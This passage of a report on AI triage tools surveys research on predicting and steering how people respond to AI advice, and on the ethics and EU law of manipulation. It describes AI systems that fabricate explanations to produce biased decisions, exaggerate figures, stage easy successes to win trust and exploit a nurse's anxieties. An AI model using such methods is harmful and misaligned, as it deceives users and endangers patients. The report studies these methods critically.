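The gains are modest, and highlighted facts showed none on this measure. The model's practical advantage is that it starts from an estimate of how people in general weigh the facts, so it needs only a few decisions from a new user. Katsikopoulos and Canellas recommend simple rules of thumb as benchmarks for complex models of behaviour, but Li and colleagues did not include such a benchmark. Because the AI is right 87% of the time, a rule such as "people do what the AI recommends" might also have predicted users'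 decisions well.

The participants also took a three-question test that separates people who go with their first intuition from people who stop to reflect. Recommendations that the AI gave immediately influenced the reflective group more than the others, possibly because they had worked out that the AI was good. When people answered first and the AI then contradicted them, the groups did not differ significantly. A hospital therefore couldn't use the test to identify which nurses would defer to the AI in a disagreement, which is when deferring changes the decision. The participants were laypeople who received no feedback on the AI's performance, and the model leaves out any effect of one decision on the next.

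### Choosing explanations to steer people

A model that predicts how people will respond to an explanation can also be used to find an explanation that gets a particular response. Li and Yin (2024) tried this on four tasks in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. An AI recommended an answer and displayed a score for how much each fact or word had contributed to it.

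The researchers collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then picked a target decision for each case and had a program adjust the contribution scores until the network predicted that people would make that decision. The only restriction was that the scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation.

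Suppose the AI predicts a low income and the designers want people to answer "high". The program might give the person's university degree a large positive score and spread negative scores, slightly larger in total, over their age, hours and occupation. The sum still favours "low", but readers will mostly notice the degree. The program began with random scores and never queried the AI model, so the explanation contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

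**The harmful aim.** Li and Yin first chose targets that would make decisions unfair. In the income task, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "won't" for every white one. They measured unfairness by how much the rates of two kinds of error differed between groups. People who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions about income, reoffending and biased texts than people who saw standard explanations, on at least one of the two measures. The evidence was weaker for toxic texts. Everyone doing the same task received the same AI recommendations, so the explanations caused the difference.

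The researchers then used the same method to improve accuracy. For each case, the target was the answer from a statistical method that combined the AI's prediction with people's independent judgement. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. It did not rise for toxic texts, where people given standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, whatever the aim of the alteration. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice the changes. The ratings support this only indirectly, because each person saw only one kind of explanation. Still, a hospital couldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to reveal that a supplier had tampered with the machine's explanations. Even the helpful version misleads people about the machine's reasons, so it is ethically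 doubtful even if the results are good.

### What the system is trained to achieve

Li and Yin changed only the target between the two versions, so whoever sets the target decides what the system does to people. For a company that sells triage software, the easiest target is acceptance, because the log records it within seconds, but a system trained on acceptance learns something different from one trained on decision quality.

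Suppose a nurse and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be the chance that it is the machine, and suppose a new display raises the chance of acceptance by *x*. The chance of a right final decision then changes by

xc − x(1 − c) = x(2c − 1)

If the machine is right in 80% of such disagreements, a display that raises acceptance by 30 percentage points raises accuracy by 18 points. If the machine is right in only 30% of them, the same display lowers accuracy by 12 points. A system rewarded for acceptance gets the same reward in both cases, so it learns only which displays and which nurses give the largest rise in acceptance, *x*. A system rewarded for right decisions also has to learn *c*, the share of disagreements in which the machine is right. Where *c* is below one half, the best display makes nurses more likely to keep their own answer.

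To learn *c*, the hospital needs the nurse's independent answer and the eventual outcome for many disagreements of each kind. Li and Yin avoided waiting for outcomes by using the combined human and AI prediction as their target, but such a system steers people towards the wrong answer wherever the combined prediction is wrong. A hospital with too few outcomes could leave the display neutral for the kinds of patient for which it doesn't know *c*.

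Even real changes in behaviour may not improve outcomes. Katsikopoulos and Canellas cite a study of judges in Virginia who received scores for defendants' risk of reoffending. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A supplier that measured acceptance in the first months could therefore have reported success.

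### Recommending what people will carry out

A person may accept a recommendation and then carry out only part of it. Suppose a machine chooses between two treatment plans. Plan A is worth 10 if the patient also follows a second step, such as returning for a check after a week, and 0 if they don't. Plan B needs no second step and is always worth 7. Adherence, the rate at which people carry out what the machine recommends, determines which plan is better:

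value of A = 10 × adherence

| Adherence to the second step | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Better recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 7 | B |
| 70% | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 90% | 9 | 7 | A |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | A |

If its designer assumed that everyone follows its advice, the machine would recommend A to all patients. At 60% adherence, patients would gain an average of 1 less than with B. The designer can make the machine recommend B or try to raise adherence, for example by sending reminders. Reminders that raise adherence to 70% make A only as good as B. Reminders that raise it to 90% make A better than B by an average of 2 per patient, so they are worthwhile if they cost less than that.

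A third way to improve the result is to predict individual behaviour. Suppose the 60% is an average of two equally large groups, one with 90% adherence and the other with 30%. A machine that can tell them apart recommends A to the first group and B to the second, for an average value of (9 + 7) / 2 = 8. This is better than recommending B to everyone, and it doesn't require persuading anyone.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet generalise this to long sequences of decisions. They describe what a doctor actually does as a mixture of the machine's policy and the doctor's usual one:

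actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

where θ is the adherence level, from 0 to 1. The machine then looks for the recommendations that give the best results after this mixing. The best set of recommendations stays the same over a range of adherence levels and switches at certain thresholds, as it does at 70% in the example above.

They also show that good advice, followed only some of the time, can be worse than no advice. In their example, a doctor's usual practice is worth 0.50. The machine recommends an unfamiliar treatment that is worth 0.55 if the doctor also takes the right next step. A doctor who starts the treatment and then falls back on habit takes the wrong next step, with bad and lasting results. By their formula, the total value is

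0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

The doctor therefore has to follow the machine more than 95% of the time for its advice to help. At about 48% adherence, the value falls to 0.27, little more than half what the doctor achieved alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in other cases the loss can be arbitrarily large. They advise organisations to calculate, before installing a system, how it would perform at different levels of adherence.

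In this example, a campaign that raised doctors' adherence from 10% to 50% would make patients worse off, even though the machine's advice is better than current practice. Persuasion would help only if it brought adherence close to 100%.

The basic model treats people's reasons for departing from the advice as unknown, which can waste useful information. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8% overall. But their overrides raised profitability for products in a growth stage, where the tool had little sales history to work from. A designer who only adapted the advice to a 29% adherence rate would miss the chance to leave new products to the merchants.

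**Exaggerating to offset discounting.** Adapting advice becomes more troubling when the machine reports a number. People often move only part of the way towards advice, so a machine could exaggerate to bring them to its own best estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) calculate how much exaggeration this takes in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. Suppose a nurse puts a patient's chance of admission at 40%, the machine's best estimate is 60%, and the nurse gives the two equal weight. If the machine honestly reports 60%, the nurse settles on 50%. The machine has to report 80% for the nurse to reach 60%.

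Liu and Sinchaisri also consider people who may consult a chatbot of their own. If there is an even chance that the nurse consults a chatbot whose estimate is 50%, and she would weight it equally with the other two estimates, their formula raises the machine's report to about 83%. The nurse then ends up at about 62% without the chatbot and 58% with it, because no single report can give 60% in both cases.

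In a test of a simpler version, 69 people made forecasts about city services. Shifting one adviser's number to offset the other's known error reduced, but did not eliminate, the average error in people's final forecasts. The theory depends on people taking the advice at face value. A nurse who discovered that "80%" meant 60% would start to discount the figure further, and a new nurse who adopted it outright would be 20 points too high. Recommending plan B to a patient who is unlikely to return for a check needs no such deception, because B is the better plan for that patient and the machine can give the reason.

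### Planning over trust

The methods described so far choose one display or recommendation at a time. A machine that works with the same person for months could also plan for how each result will affect what the person lets it do later. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) developed a way for robots to do this by treating trust as a hidden state. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from the person's behaviour and uses the estimate to plan.

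The mathematical framework is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing a series of actions when an important fact is hidden. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the same method for a robot whose human supervisor can take over. One main part of the model describes how trust changes, for instance after the robot succeeds or fails, and the other describes how trust affects what the person does, such as whether they take over. To fit such a model, researchers need an outside measure of trust, and this paper uses a questionnaire that rates it from 1 to 7. Behavioural scientists can supply the questionnaire and the theory of how trust changes, while engineers supply the planner.

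An example with invented numbers shows why a robot might do easy tasks first. A robot has to clear away a plastic bottle and a wine glass while a person watches and can step in. The robot never drops anything, but the person doesn't know that. People with high trust let it take the glass 80% of the time, and people with low trust 30%. Both groups let it take the bottle 90% of the time. The robot initially estimates a 20% chance that the person has high trust, and raises this to 80% once the person has seen it move the bottle safely. It gets 1 point for clearing the bottle, 3 for clearing the glass, and none for an object the person clears.

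At first, the person will let the robot take the glass with probability

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

After the robot has moved the bottle, the probability is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

If the robot starts with the glass, its expected total is 0.40 × 3 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.10. If it starts with the bottle, the bottle contributes 0.90. The person then lets it move the glass 70% of the time if they let it move the bottle and 40% of the time otherwise, or 67% on average, so the expected total is 0.90 + 0.67 × 3 = 2.91. If the calculation ignored trust and assumed the person would accept everything, both orders would have the same total.

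The robot also learns when the person stops it. If it reaches for the glass first and the person steps in, Bayes' rule lowers its estimated probability of high trust from 20% to about 7%, because people with low trust step in much more often. It might then plan more easy tasks before trying the next glass.

This plan is weak because moving a plastic bottle successfully shows little about whether the robot can handle glass. Suppose the robot breaks 30% of the glasses it lifts, and that a success is worth 3 and a broken glass −10. Each attempt is then worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9 on average, so the person should carry the glass. A planner rewarded for results would leave the glass to the person, or at least avoid building up trust beforehand. A planner rewarded for being allowed to act would still start with the bottle, and that real success would persuade the person to let the robot carry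 the glass, which is a bad decision.

Biswas and colleagues found that people carry beliefs about a machine from one task to another, which leaves them open to this. If a hospital introduces its triage machine on sprained ankles, nurses may also accept the urgency levels it assigns for chest pain. To avoid misplaced trust, the hospital could report the machine's record separately for each kind of patient.

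*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a later planner that aims for accurate beliefs. It tracks what the person and the robot each believe about the other's intentions and capabilities, and acts to correct mistakes. In the paper's experiments, this improved team performance and raised trust. Correcting people's beliefs can therefore raise trust when the robot is better than they think, though it should lower trust when they overrate the robot.

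### Testing designs when people's reactions change

A display that works at first may stop working over time. Hrnjic and Tomczak warn of "nudge creep", in which people who know they are being nudged adapt until the nudge has no effect. Nurses may also grow tired of alerts, come to rely on the machine too much, or gradually learn when it is wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

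They propose measuring four effects at any given time. In an invented example, a hospital compares four randomly chosen groups of nurses on day 60 of a trial.

| Nurses' experience of the machine | Correct triage levels on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 60% |
| Had it for the first time on day 60 | 70% |
| Had it every day | 66% |
| Had it every day until day 59, then lost it | 55% |

The **immediate effect** is the difference between first-time users and nurses who have never had the machine (70 − 60 = +10 points). The **habituation effect** is the difference between everyday users and first-time users (66 − 70 = −4). These add up to the **global effect** of having the machine throughout (66 − 60 = +6). The **skilling effect** is the difference between nurses who have just lost the machine and those who never had it (55 − 60 = −5), which suggests that nurses have become worse at triage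 on their own.

A trial that measured only the global effect would show a gain of 6 points. It would not show that the gain had earlier been larger, or that the hospital would have a problem if the system went down. An immediate loss followed by improvement would instead suggest that nurses need practice before they use the machine on real patients.

A negative habituation effect could mean that the nurses have started accepting everything or that they have started ignoring everything, and these problems need different remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the nurses, which again calls for the behavioural scientists. Having nurses enter their own level first for a sample of patients would also help to distinguish the two causes.

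Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to get all four groups at each point in time. The hospital randomly assigns some nurses to have the machine throughout and some never to have it. Others start without it and receive it on different dates, and the rest start with it and lose it on different dates.

Many trials instead decide at random, patient by patient, whether to show the machine's answer. This is convenient, but it biases the result if nurses' responses change with exposure. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time, and seeing its answer makes a nurse 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it at first and 30 points more likely after long daily use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, each extra point of agreement with such a machine adds 0.6 points of accuracy, so permanent use would eventually raise accuracy by 18 points. In a trial that shows the answer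 for only half the patients, nurses get half the exposure, and agreement rises by only 20 points. A long trial would therefore report a gain of 12 points, a third less than the true benefit. If nurses grew tired of the machine instead, the trial would overstate the machine's benefit.

In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, the stepped design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than patient-by-patient assignment when the change in behaviour was strong. When the change was half as strong, it needed about 833. A single emergency department has too few nurses for that. It could compare nurses who always have the machine with nurses who never do, which gives the global effect but not the other three. Nurses on the same ward also talk to one another, and one group's complaints can change how another group responds. Wang and Baiocchi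 suggest assigning whole wards or hospitals when this is likely, which requires an even larger trial.

Their method also depends on the machine staying the same during the trial, but the systems in the design loop adapt to their users. If the screen and the nurses both change, the hospital can't tell which caused a rise in accuracy. It could freeze the user model during the trial, but the result would then apply only to the frozen version. Or it could let the system keep adapting, leave a randomly chosen group of nurses on the original screen, and regularly compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other nurses' patients.

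## When persuasion becomes manipulation

A field trial can show that a new screen improves triage, but not whether the hospital treated its nurses fairly in getting them to follow it. The altered explanations that Li and Yin tested could improve people's decisions while misleading them about the machine's reasons. Whether good results can excuse such a method is an ethical question and, in the European Union, partly a legal one.

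### Four kinds of influence

Philosophers sort the ways of changing someone's decision by what each does to the person's own judgement and options.

| Kind | How it works | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers reasons that the person can weigh and reject | The hospital shows nurses how many emergencies the machine caught and how many they caught |
| Nudging | Changes how the choice looks, but leaves every option open at about the same cost | The form opens with the machine's level filled in |
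| Manipulation | Deceives the person or gets round their judgement | The screen shows whichever reasons make agreement most likely, as if they were the machine's main ones |
| Coercion | Threatens a cost so high that refusing is no longer an acceptable option | The hospital dismisses any nurse who overrides more than 5% of levels |

The kinds overlap, and authors disagree about where nudging belongs. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. This definition covers both warning labels and pre-filled forms.

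The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that a warning label is rational persuasion because it only informs people. They reserve "nudge" for influences that use flaws in how people decide, such as the tendency to leave a default alone. They also count time, trouble and social disapproval as costs, so a screen that makes disagreeing embarrassing may be more than a nudge. Their main worry is about control. *A Note on the Ethics of Nudges* (Naked Capitalism, 2016) summarises the charge that nudges appeal to people's lower instincts instead of their reason, and that people lose control over their own preferences.

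*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Being hidden is what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. A nurse whose employer threatens her knows she is being pressured, but if her employer manipulates her, she believes that she decided for herself. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but consider the damage to their autonomy the deeper harm.

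Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. A friend who openly plays on someone's guilt is manipulating them, even if both know it. On one rival account, manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the method gives the other person a good reason for it. This account fits a display that software has tuned to raise acceptance, even if nobody planned a deception. The system is rewarded for acceptance whether or not the nurse has a reason to accept.

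The definitions classify the same screen differently. Suppose a hospital fills in the machine's suggested level in advance and tells the nurses that it does so because they accept more levels that way. For Thaler and Sunstein, this is a nudge and may well be a good one. For Hausman and Welch, it is a nudge that weakens the nurses' control over their decision. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it is not manipulation, because the hospital hid nothing. On the careless-influence account, it depends on whether the hospital fills in the level for every patient or only for those on whom the machine has a good record. In this report, manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement. This includes influence that people notice, because a nurse can fail to resist a method she knows about.

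The legal scholar Karen Yeung adds a concern about scale and speed. Her paper *'Hypernudge'* (2016) contrasts a canteen that puts the salad in front of the lasagne with software that watches each person and keeps rearranging their choices based on what it learns. Customers can notice and discuss the canteen's nudge because it is the same for everyone and stays put, whereas a hypernudge differs between two nurses at neighbouring desks and may have changed by tomorrow. Yeung doubts that notice and consent can make such systems legitimate. In the IEET commentary *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, the philosopher John Danaher reads her argument as being about a threat to freedom. The adaptive screens that behavioural scientists and data scientists build together are hypernudges in this sense, although one that adapts to expose the machine's errors is less worrying than one that adapts to hide them.

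### An argument for persuading people to defer

A hospital that wants its nurses to accept more of the machine's levels could defend a method as follows.

1. The machine decides better than the nurses on this class of patient.
2. The nurses who refuse its levels do so through error.
3. The method does not deceive the nurses or get round their judgement.
4. The nurses can still refuse at little cost.

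Therefore the hospital may use the method.

The first two premises concern the results, and the last two concern how the nurses are treated. A hospital may show its nurses an honest record of the machine's performance even if it is unsure whether their refusals are mistaken, because the nurses can judge the record for themselves. If it uses a method that relies less on their judgement and more on its own, it needs better evidence that the machine is superior and the refusals are wrong.

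### Better by whose measure

Suppose that in a year the nurses would miss 50 emergencies and raise 400 false alarms, while the machine would miss 20 and raise 1,000. The machine would catch 30 more emergencies but raise 600 more false alarms, or 20 for each extra emergency caught. It is better only for someone who thinks a missed emergency is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The managers who bought the machine may think so, but a nurse who has to find beds for the false alarms may disagree, and so may a patient whose treatment they delay.

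Thaler and Sunstein try to avoid imposing anyone else's standard. They say a nudge should lead people to what they would choose if they made no errors of reasoning, which they call people's "purified" preferences. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, replies that this standard conflicts with behavioural economics, which finds that people have no stable ranking of their options to purify. If nurses rate missed emergencies as 30 times as bad when the question mentions deaths and 10 times as bad when it mentions crowding, the hospital can't decide which ratio to use by appealing to what the nurses really want.

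The objection is less damaging in triage than in, say, choosing a pension, because the hospital can check what happened to the patients. A machine that misses fewer emergencies and raises fewer false alarms is better however the two errors are weighed. If it makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, the hospital can first agree with its clinicians how to weigh them, and then persuade people only about the forecasts. That won't work for decisions like those in DARPA's triage programme, where there is only enough blood for one casualty and experts disagree about who should get it. In such cases the hospital can argue for a policy, but it can't claim that people who reject the machine's choice are mistaken.

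### Refusals that carry information

A nurse may override the machine because she has seen that the patient is grey and breathless. Her override protects that patient and also gives the hospital information about the machine. For example, if overrides for breathless patients double in January, a new illness missing from the training records may be spreading. Persuading nurses not to override the machine would remove that warning.

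The hospital can address this by comparing past overrides with outcomes and trying to persuade nurses only where overriding did harm. It can also let nurses mark a level as doubtful without changing it, so the hospital still learns when they disagree. But even if the hospital chooses its targets well, they will usually include some overrides that were right. Suppose 80 of 100 overrides for sprained ankles were mistakes and 20 were right. A method that halves both kinds prevents 40 mistakes and 10 good corrections.

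Giving nurses reasons can discourage bad overrides while preserving good ones. If nurses learn that four out of five overrides for sprained ankles made triage worse, one with only a hunch has reason to accept the machine's triage level, but one who has noticed that the foot is cold and pale still has reason to override it. A pre-filled level makes it easier for both not to object. So when a hospital can't easily tell good overrides from bad ones in advance, it has a practical reason to prefer rational persuasion, apart from any concern for the nurses' autonomy.

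### Methods that work only unnoticed

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges typically work best when people are unaware of them. If a method stops working once people know about it, it is hard to argue that it respects their judgement.

Thaler and Sunstein's answer is the political philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. An employer can apply the same test by asking whether it could tell its staff what method it uses and why, and whether the method would still work once they knew. Some of the methods described earlier clearly fail. Reporting 80% so that a nurse will settle on 60% works only if she takes the number at face value. Another method withholds advice at random to keep confident users receptive, and telling them so would not make it work any better.

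How much a disclosure protects people depends on how specific it is. Bovens distinguishes openness about a general policy from openness about each use of it. A line in the staff handbook that "screens may encourage use of the system" is the first kind. A note beside the box, explaining that the level is pre-filled because people then accept it more often, would help a nurse more when deciding about a patient.

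Experiments suggest that defaults do not need to be hidden to influence people's choices. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form's default answers influenced choices both when people learned about the defaults beforehand and when they learned afterwards and could revise their answers. Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, used a default to raise contributions to climate protection. Telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken the effect. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found that people judged defaults to be more ethical when the designers disclosed them, but that disclosure did not reduce the effect on their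 choices.

These results show that a default can work without deceit, but they help the defenders of nudging less than they may seem to. If people know about an influence and it moves them just as far, either they are content to follow it or they don't know how to correct for it, and only the first is reassuring. An experiment on advance directives cannot easily separate the two, because there is no right answer to check people's choices against.

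A hospital could test whether a note telling nurses about the default helps them use their own judgement, because some of the machine's levels are wrong. Suppose that with a pre-filled form nurses accept 90% of the right levels and 60% of the wrong ones. If those figures change to 88% and 40% once the note is added, the nurses have used the information to check the wrong levels more closely. If the figures stay the same, the hospital has been honest with its nurses, but the default still bypasses their judgement as much as before. Passing the publicity test is therefore necessary, but not enough to show that a method respects judgement.

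The experiments also concern defaults, which don't hide the facts of a case. Readers respond to an altered explanation because they believe it gives the machine's real reasons, so there is much less reason to expect it to keep working once the alteration is disclosed.

### Workers who cannot easily refuse

The philosopher Yashar Saghai proposed in 2013 that an influence leaves someone in control if they could easily act otherwise when they don't want to go along with it. A nurse who can type a different triage level formally meets this condition, but the hospital may make overrides difficult. It may require a two-minute form for each one, which adds 40% to 67% to a triage that takes three to five minutes, while the queue grows. Or managers may post each nurse's override rate on the wall and discuss it at the annual review. A nurse who dislikes the screen would also have to leave her job to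 avoid it, whereas a shopper can just leave a website.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses Uber as one of its cases. The ride-hailing company explored ways to influence its drivers as well as its customers. A firm that controls both a worker's income and what the worker sees on screen can present an offer as optional and still make it expensive to decline.

An employer can fairly reply that it gives orders all the time. Nobody thinks a hospital wrongly coerces its nurses by requiring them to wash their hands. If the hospital has good evidence that the machine should decide some class of cases, it could make that a rule. Nurses can see a rule, dispute it and take it to their union, none of which they can do with an influence they haven't noticed.

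That reply is sound, but it changes the argument. A hospital that requires nurses to accept the machine's levels has to justify the order, and can no longer defend itself by saying they were free to refuse. A hospital should avoid making acceptance officially optional while unofficially penalising refusal, because its records would then show nurses agreeing with levels they only put up with. If it wants to claim that acceptance is voluntary, it has to make overriding about as quick as accepting and keep override rates out of appraisals. It can still investigate overrides that harmed patients, provided it also investigates acceptances that harmed them.

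### Five cases

An honest track record is the easiest method to defend. The hospital tells nurses that the machine caught 92 of the last 100 emergencies and that nurses working alone caught 85. This gives the nurses a reason to rely on the machine, which they can question, and it remains a good reason if the hospital admits it is trying to persuade them. But the hospital still chooses how to present the figures. "Catches 92" sounds better than "misses 8", and a single overall figure can hide that the machine does worse than the nurses on infants. One check on the hospital's honesty is whether it would have published the results, broken down in the same way, if they had favoured the nurses.

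**A token adjustment slider** is harder to judge. A hospital might let nurses move the machine's risk estimate by 2 percentage points, mainly because even that much control makes people more willing to accept the machine's estimates. Whether the slider is a token depends on where the thresholds lie. If patients with a risk above 6% get level 2, a nurse can use the slider to move a patient at 5% to level 2, but not a grey, breathless patient whom the machine puts at 1%. The participants in the maths-test experiments knew the limits, so nobody deceived them about how much control they had. The hospital may offer the slider if it tells nurses the limits and also lets them keep a full override. It deceives them if it lets them believe that the slider can correct a serious error.

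An **explanation that is true but selectively chosen** can also manipulate. Suppose the machine recommends level 4 because the patient is young and has normal vital signs, and because nobody recorded a breathing rate, which the machine then treated as normal. The screen mentions only the age and the vital signs. Everything on it is true, but the nurse gets a false idea of how well supported the level is. This is deceptive even if the level is right. Explanations have to be selective, since one that listed everything would be useless at a triage desk, so the ethical question is how the hospital chooses what to show. It could openly say that it shows the factors with the most influence on the result, or the ones most likely to reveal an error. It could not say that it shows the ones that make nurses agree, because nurses would stop relying on the explanations.

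The **robot that stages easy successes** does move the plastic bottle safely, but the plan works only because the person infers that it can handle wine glasses too, which doesn't follow. Even if the robot never breaks a glass, the person has reached the right conclusion on poor evidence, when the designers could have shown them its record with glasses. Starting with easy tasks is a normal way to introduce a new colleague, and it avoids this problem if the programme is open and asks at each stage only for the trust that those tasks support.

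The last case is **a message tailored to one worker's anxieties**. The system has data on a nurse who missed a case of blood poisoning last year and has repeatedly checked her decisions since. When she is about to override a level on a night shift, it sends her a reminder that a missed emergency can end a career. It doesn't send this reminder to her colleagues, because fear doesn't sway them. This is manipulation on Susser and colleagues' definition if she doesn't know that the system has picked out her weak point. Even if she does know, it is manipulation on the wider definition, because the message works by frightening her and gives her no information about the patient. It also makes refusing harder. Tailoring isn't wrong in itself. If the same system detected that she was unsure about infants and showed her the machine's record on infants, it would be adapting to what she needs to make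 a judgment.

### When the patient bears the result

A nurse could consent to some of these methods. If she knows that she gets careless towards the end of a shift, she might welcome a default or even a stern reminder, just as people ask friends to hold them to a diet. Her consent deals with the complaint that the hospital is going behind her back, but it can't settle everything, because she is agreeing to a way of making decisions about other people.

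The case for persuasion is sometimes stronger when a person's decisions affect someone else. Much of the debate about nudging concerns paternalism, or steering people for their own good, and critics answer that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes. That objection doesn't apply to a nurse whose mistakes harm her patient, so her hospital has good reason to change her behaviour. It still shouldn't deceive her, because it is also asking her to use her judgement on the patient's behalf, and she can't do that with false information.

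Patients can rarely consent individually. Some arrive unconscious, and discussing interface design would take up most of the few minutes available. The hospital can instead ask whether it could defend the method to patients in general, including those for whom it turns out badly. Suppose nurses and the machine disagree about 1,000 patients a year on a yes-or-no question, and the machine is right about 800 of them. A new display makes nurses accept the machine's answer 30 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. As a result, 240 more patients get the right decision and 60 more get the wrong one.

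If nobody could have predicted who the 60 would be, each patient had a better chance with the display than without it and could reasonably have agreed to it. If most of the 60 are infants, their parents could not reasonably have agreed, because the infants would get worse care so that adults could get better care. The remedy is to switch the display off for infants. The total of 180 extra correct decisions would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a hospital has to publish outcomes by patient group and show them to somebody who speaks for patients.

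Applying the publicity test to patients can also expose problems with methods that staff would accept. Nurses might not object to a screen that spares them from thinking about minor cases. But the hospital should also be able to tell patients in the waiting room that it designed the screen so that nurses would seldom question the machine. If it would be reluctant to tell them, it may be using the nurse to reassure patients that a person has checked the machine's decision.

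### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, a law on AI systems that entered into force in August 2024, prohibits some forms of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission, which runs the EU's administration, sets out its reading of the article in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. All four of these conditions have to hold:

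- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have;
- this causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

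It must also be plausible that the technique distorts the decision and that the distorted decision leads to the harm. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Court of Justice of the EU gives the authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

**What counts as a technique.** Subliminal techniques work below or beyond conscious awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. The Act does not define purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission understands purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The Commission's definition includes influences that people notice but cannot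 resist, so it is closer to the wider definition of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues'. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

Manipulation does not have to be intentional, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative behaviour from its training data or from feedback that rewards it. If a supplier's triage screen learned by itself which explanations make nurses give in, the supplier could therefore not defend itself by pointing out that no employee had written them. The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour, but only if the provider took suitable precautions against reasonably likely significant harm.

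The Commission also draws on EU consumer law to explain what it means to distort a decision. Under that law, accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. By analogy, a selective explanation could count as deceptive even if every statement in it is true.

**The harm threshold.** The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Injury and death qualify, but bruises and passing discomfort usually don't. The same technique can therefore be lawful in one workplace and prohibited in another. A misleading screen that gets warehouse packers to accept a slightly oversized box does no significant harm. One that gets a nurse to leave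 an emergency patient in the waiting room may well cause significant harm, and the article protects the patient because it covers harm to "another person".

The threshold also permits methods that the ethical argument rules out. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to the user's health outweighs it. That example weighs gains and losses for one person, so it doesn't establish whether a hospital could justify a deceptive display that harmed 60 patients because it helped 240 others. A hospital would be unwise to assume so, since the article's test is whether the practice is likely to harm somebody.

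The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as influence that is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people to evaluate that information and choose freely. Most of what an employer does to encourage the use of a machine falls outside the ban, either because it is lawful persuasion or because it is not a technique that an AI system deploys. Training sessions, published track records and managers' pep talks are outside for the second reason. A visible default would rarely be banned either, but the Commission does treat dark patterns, meaning interface designs that mislead or pressure users, as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques where they are likely to cause significant harm.

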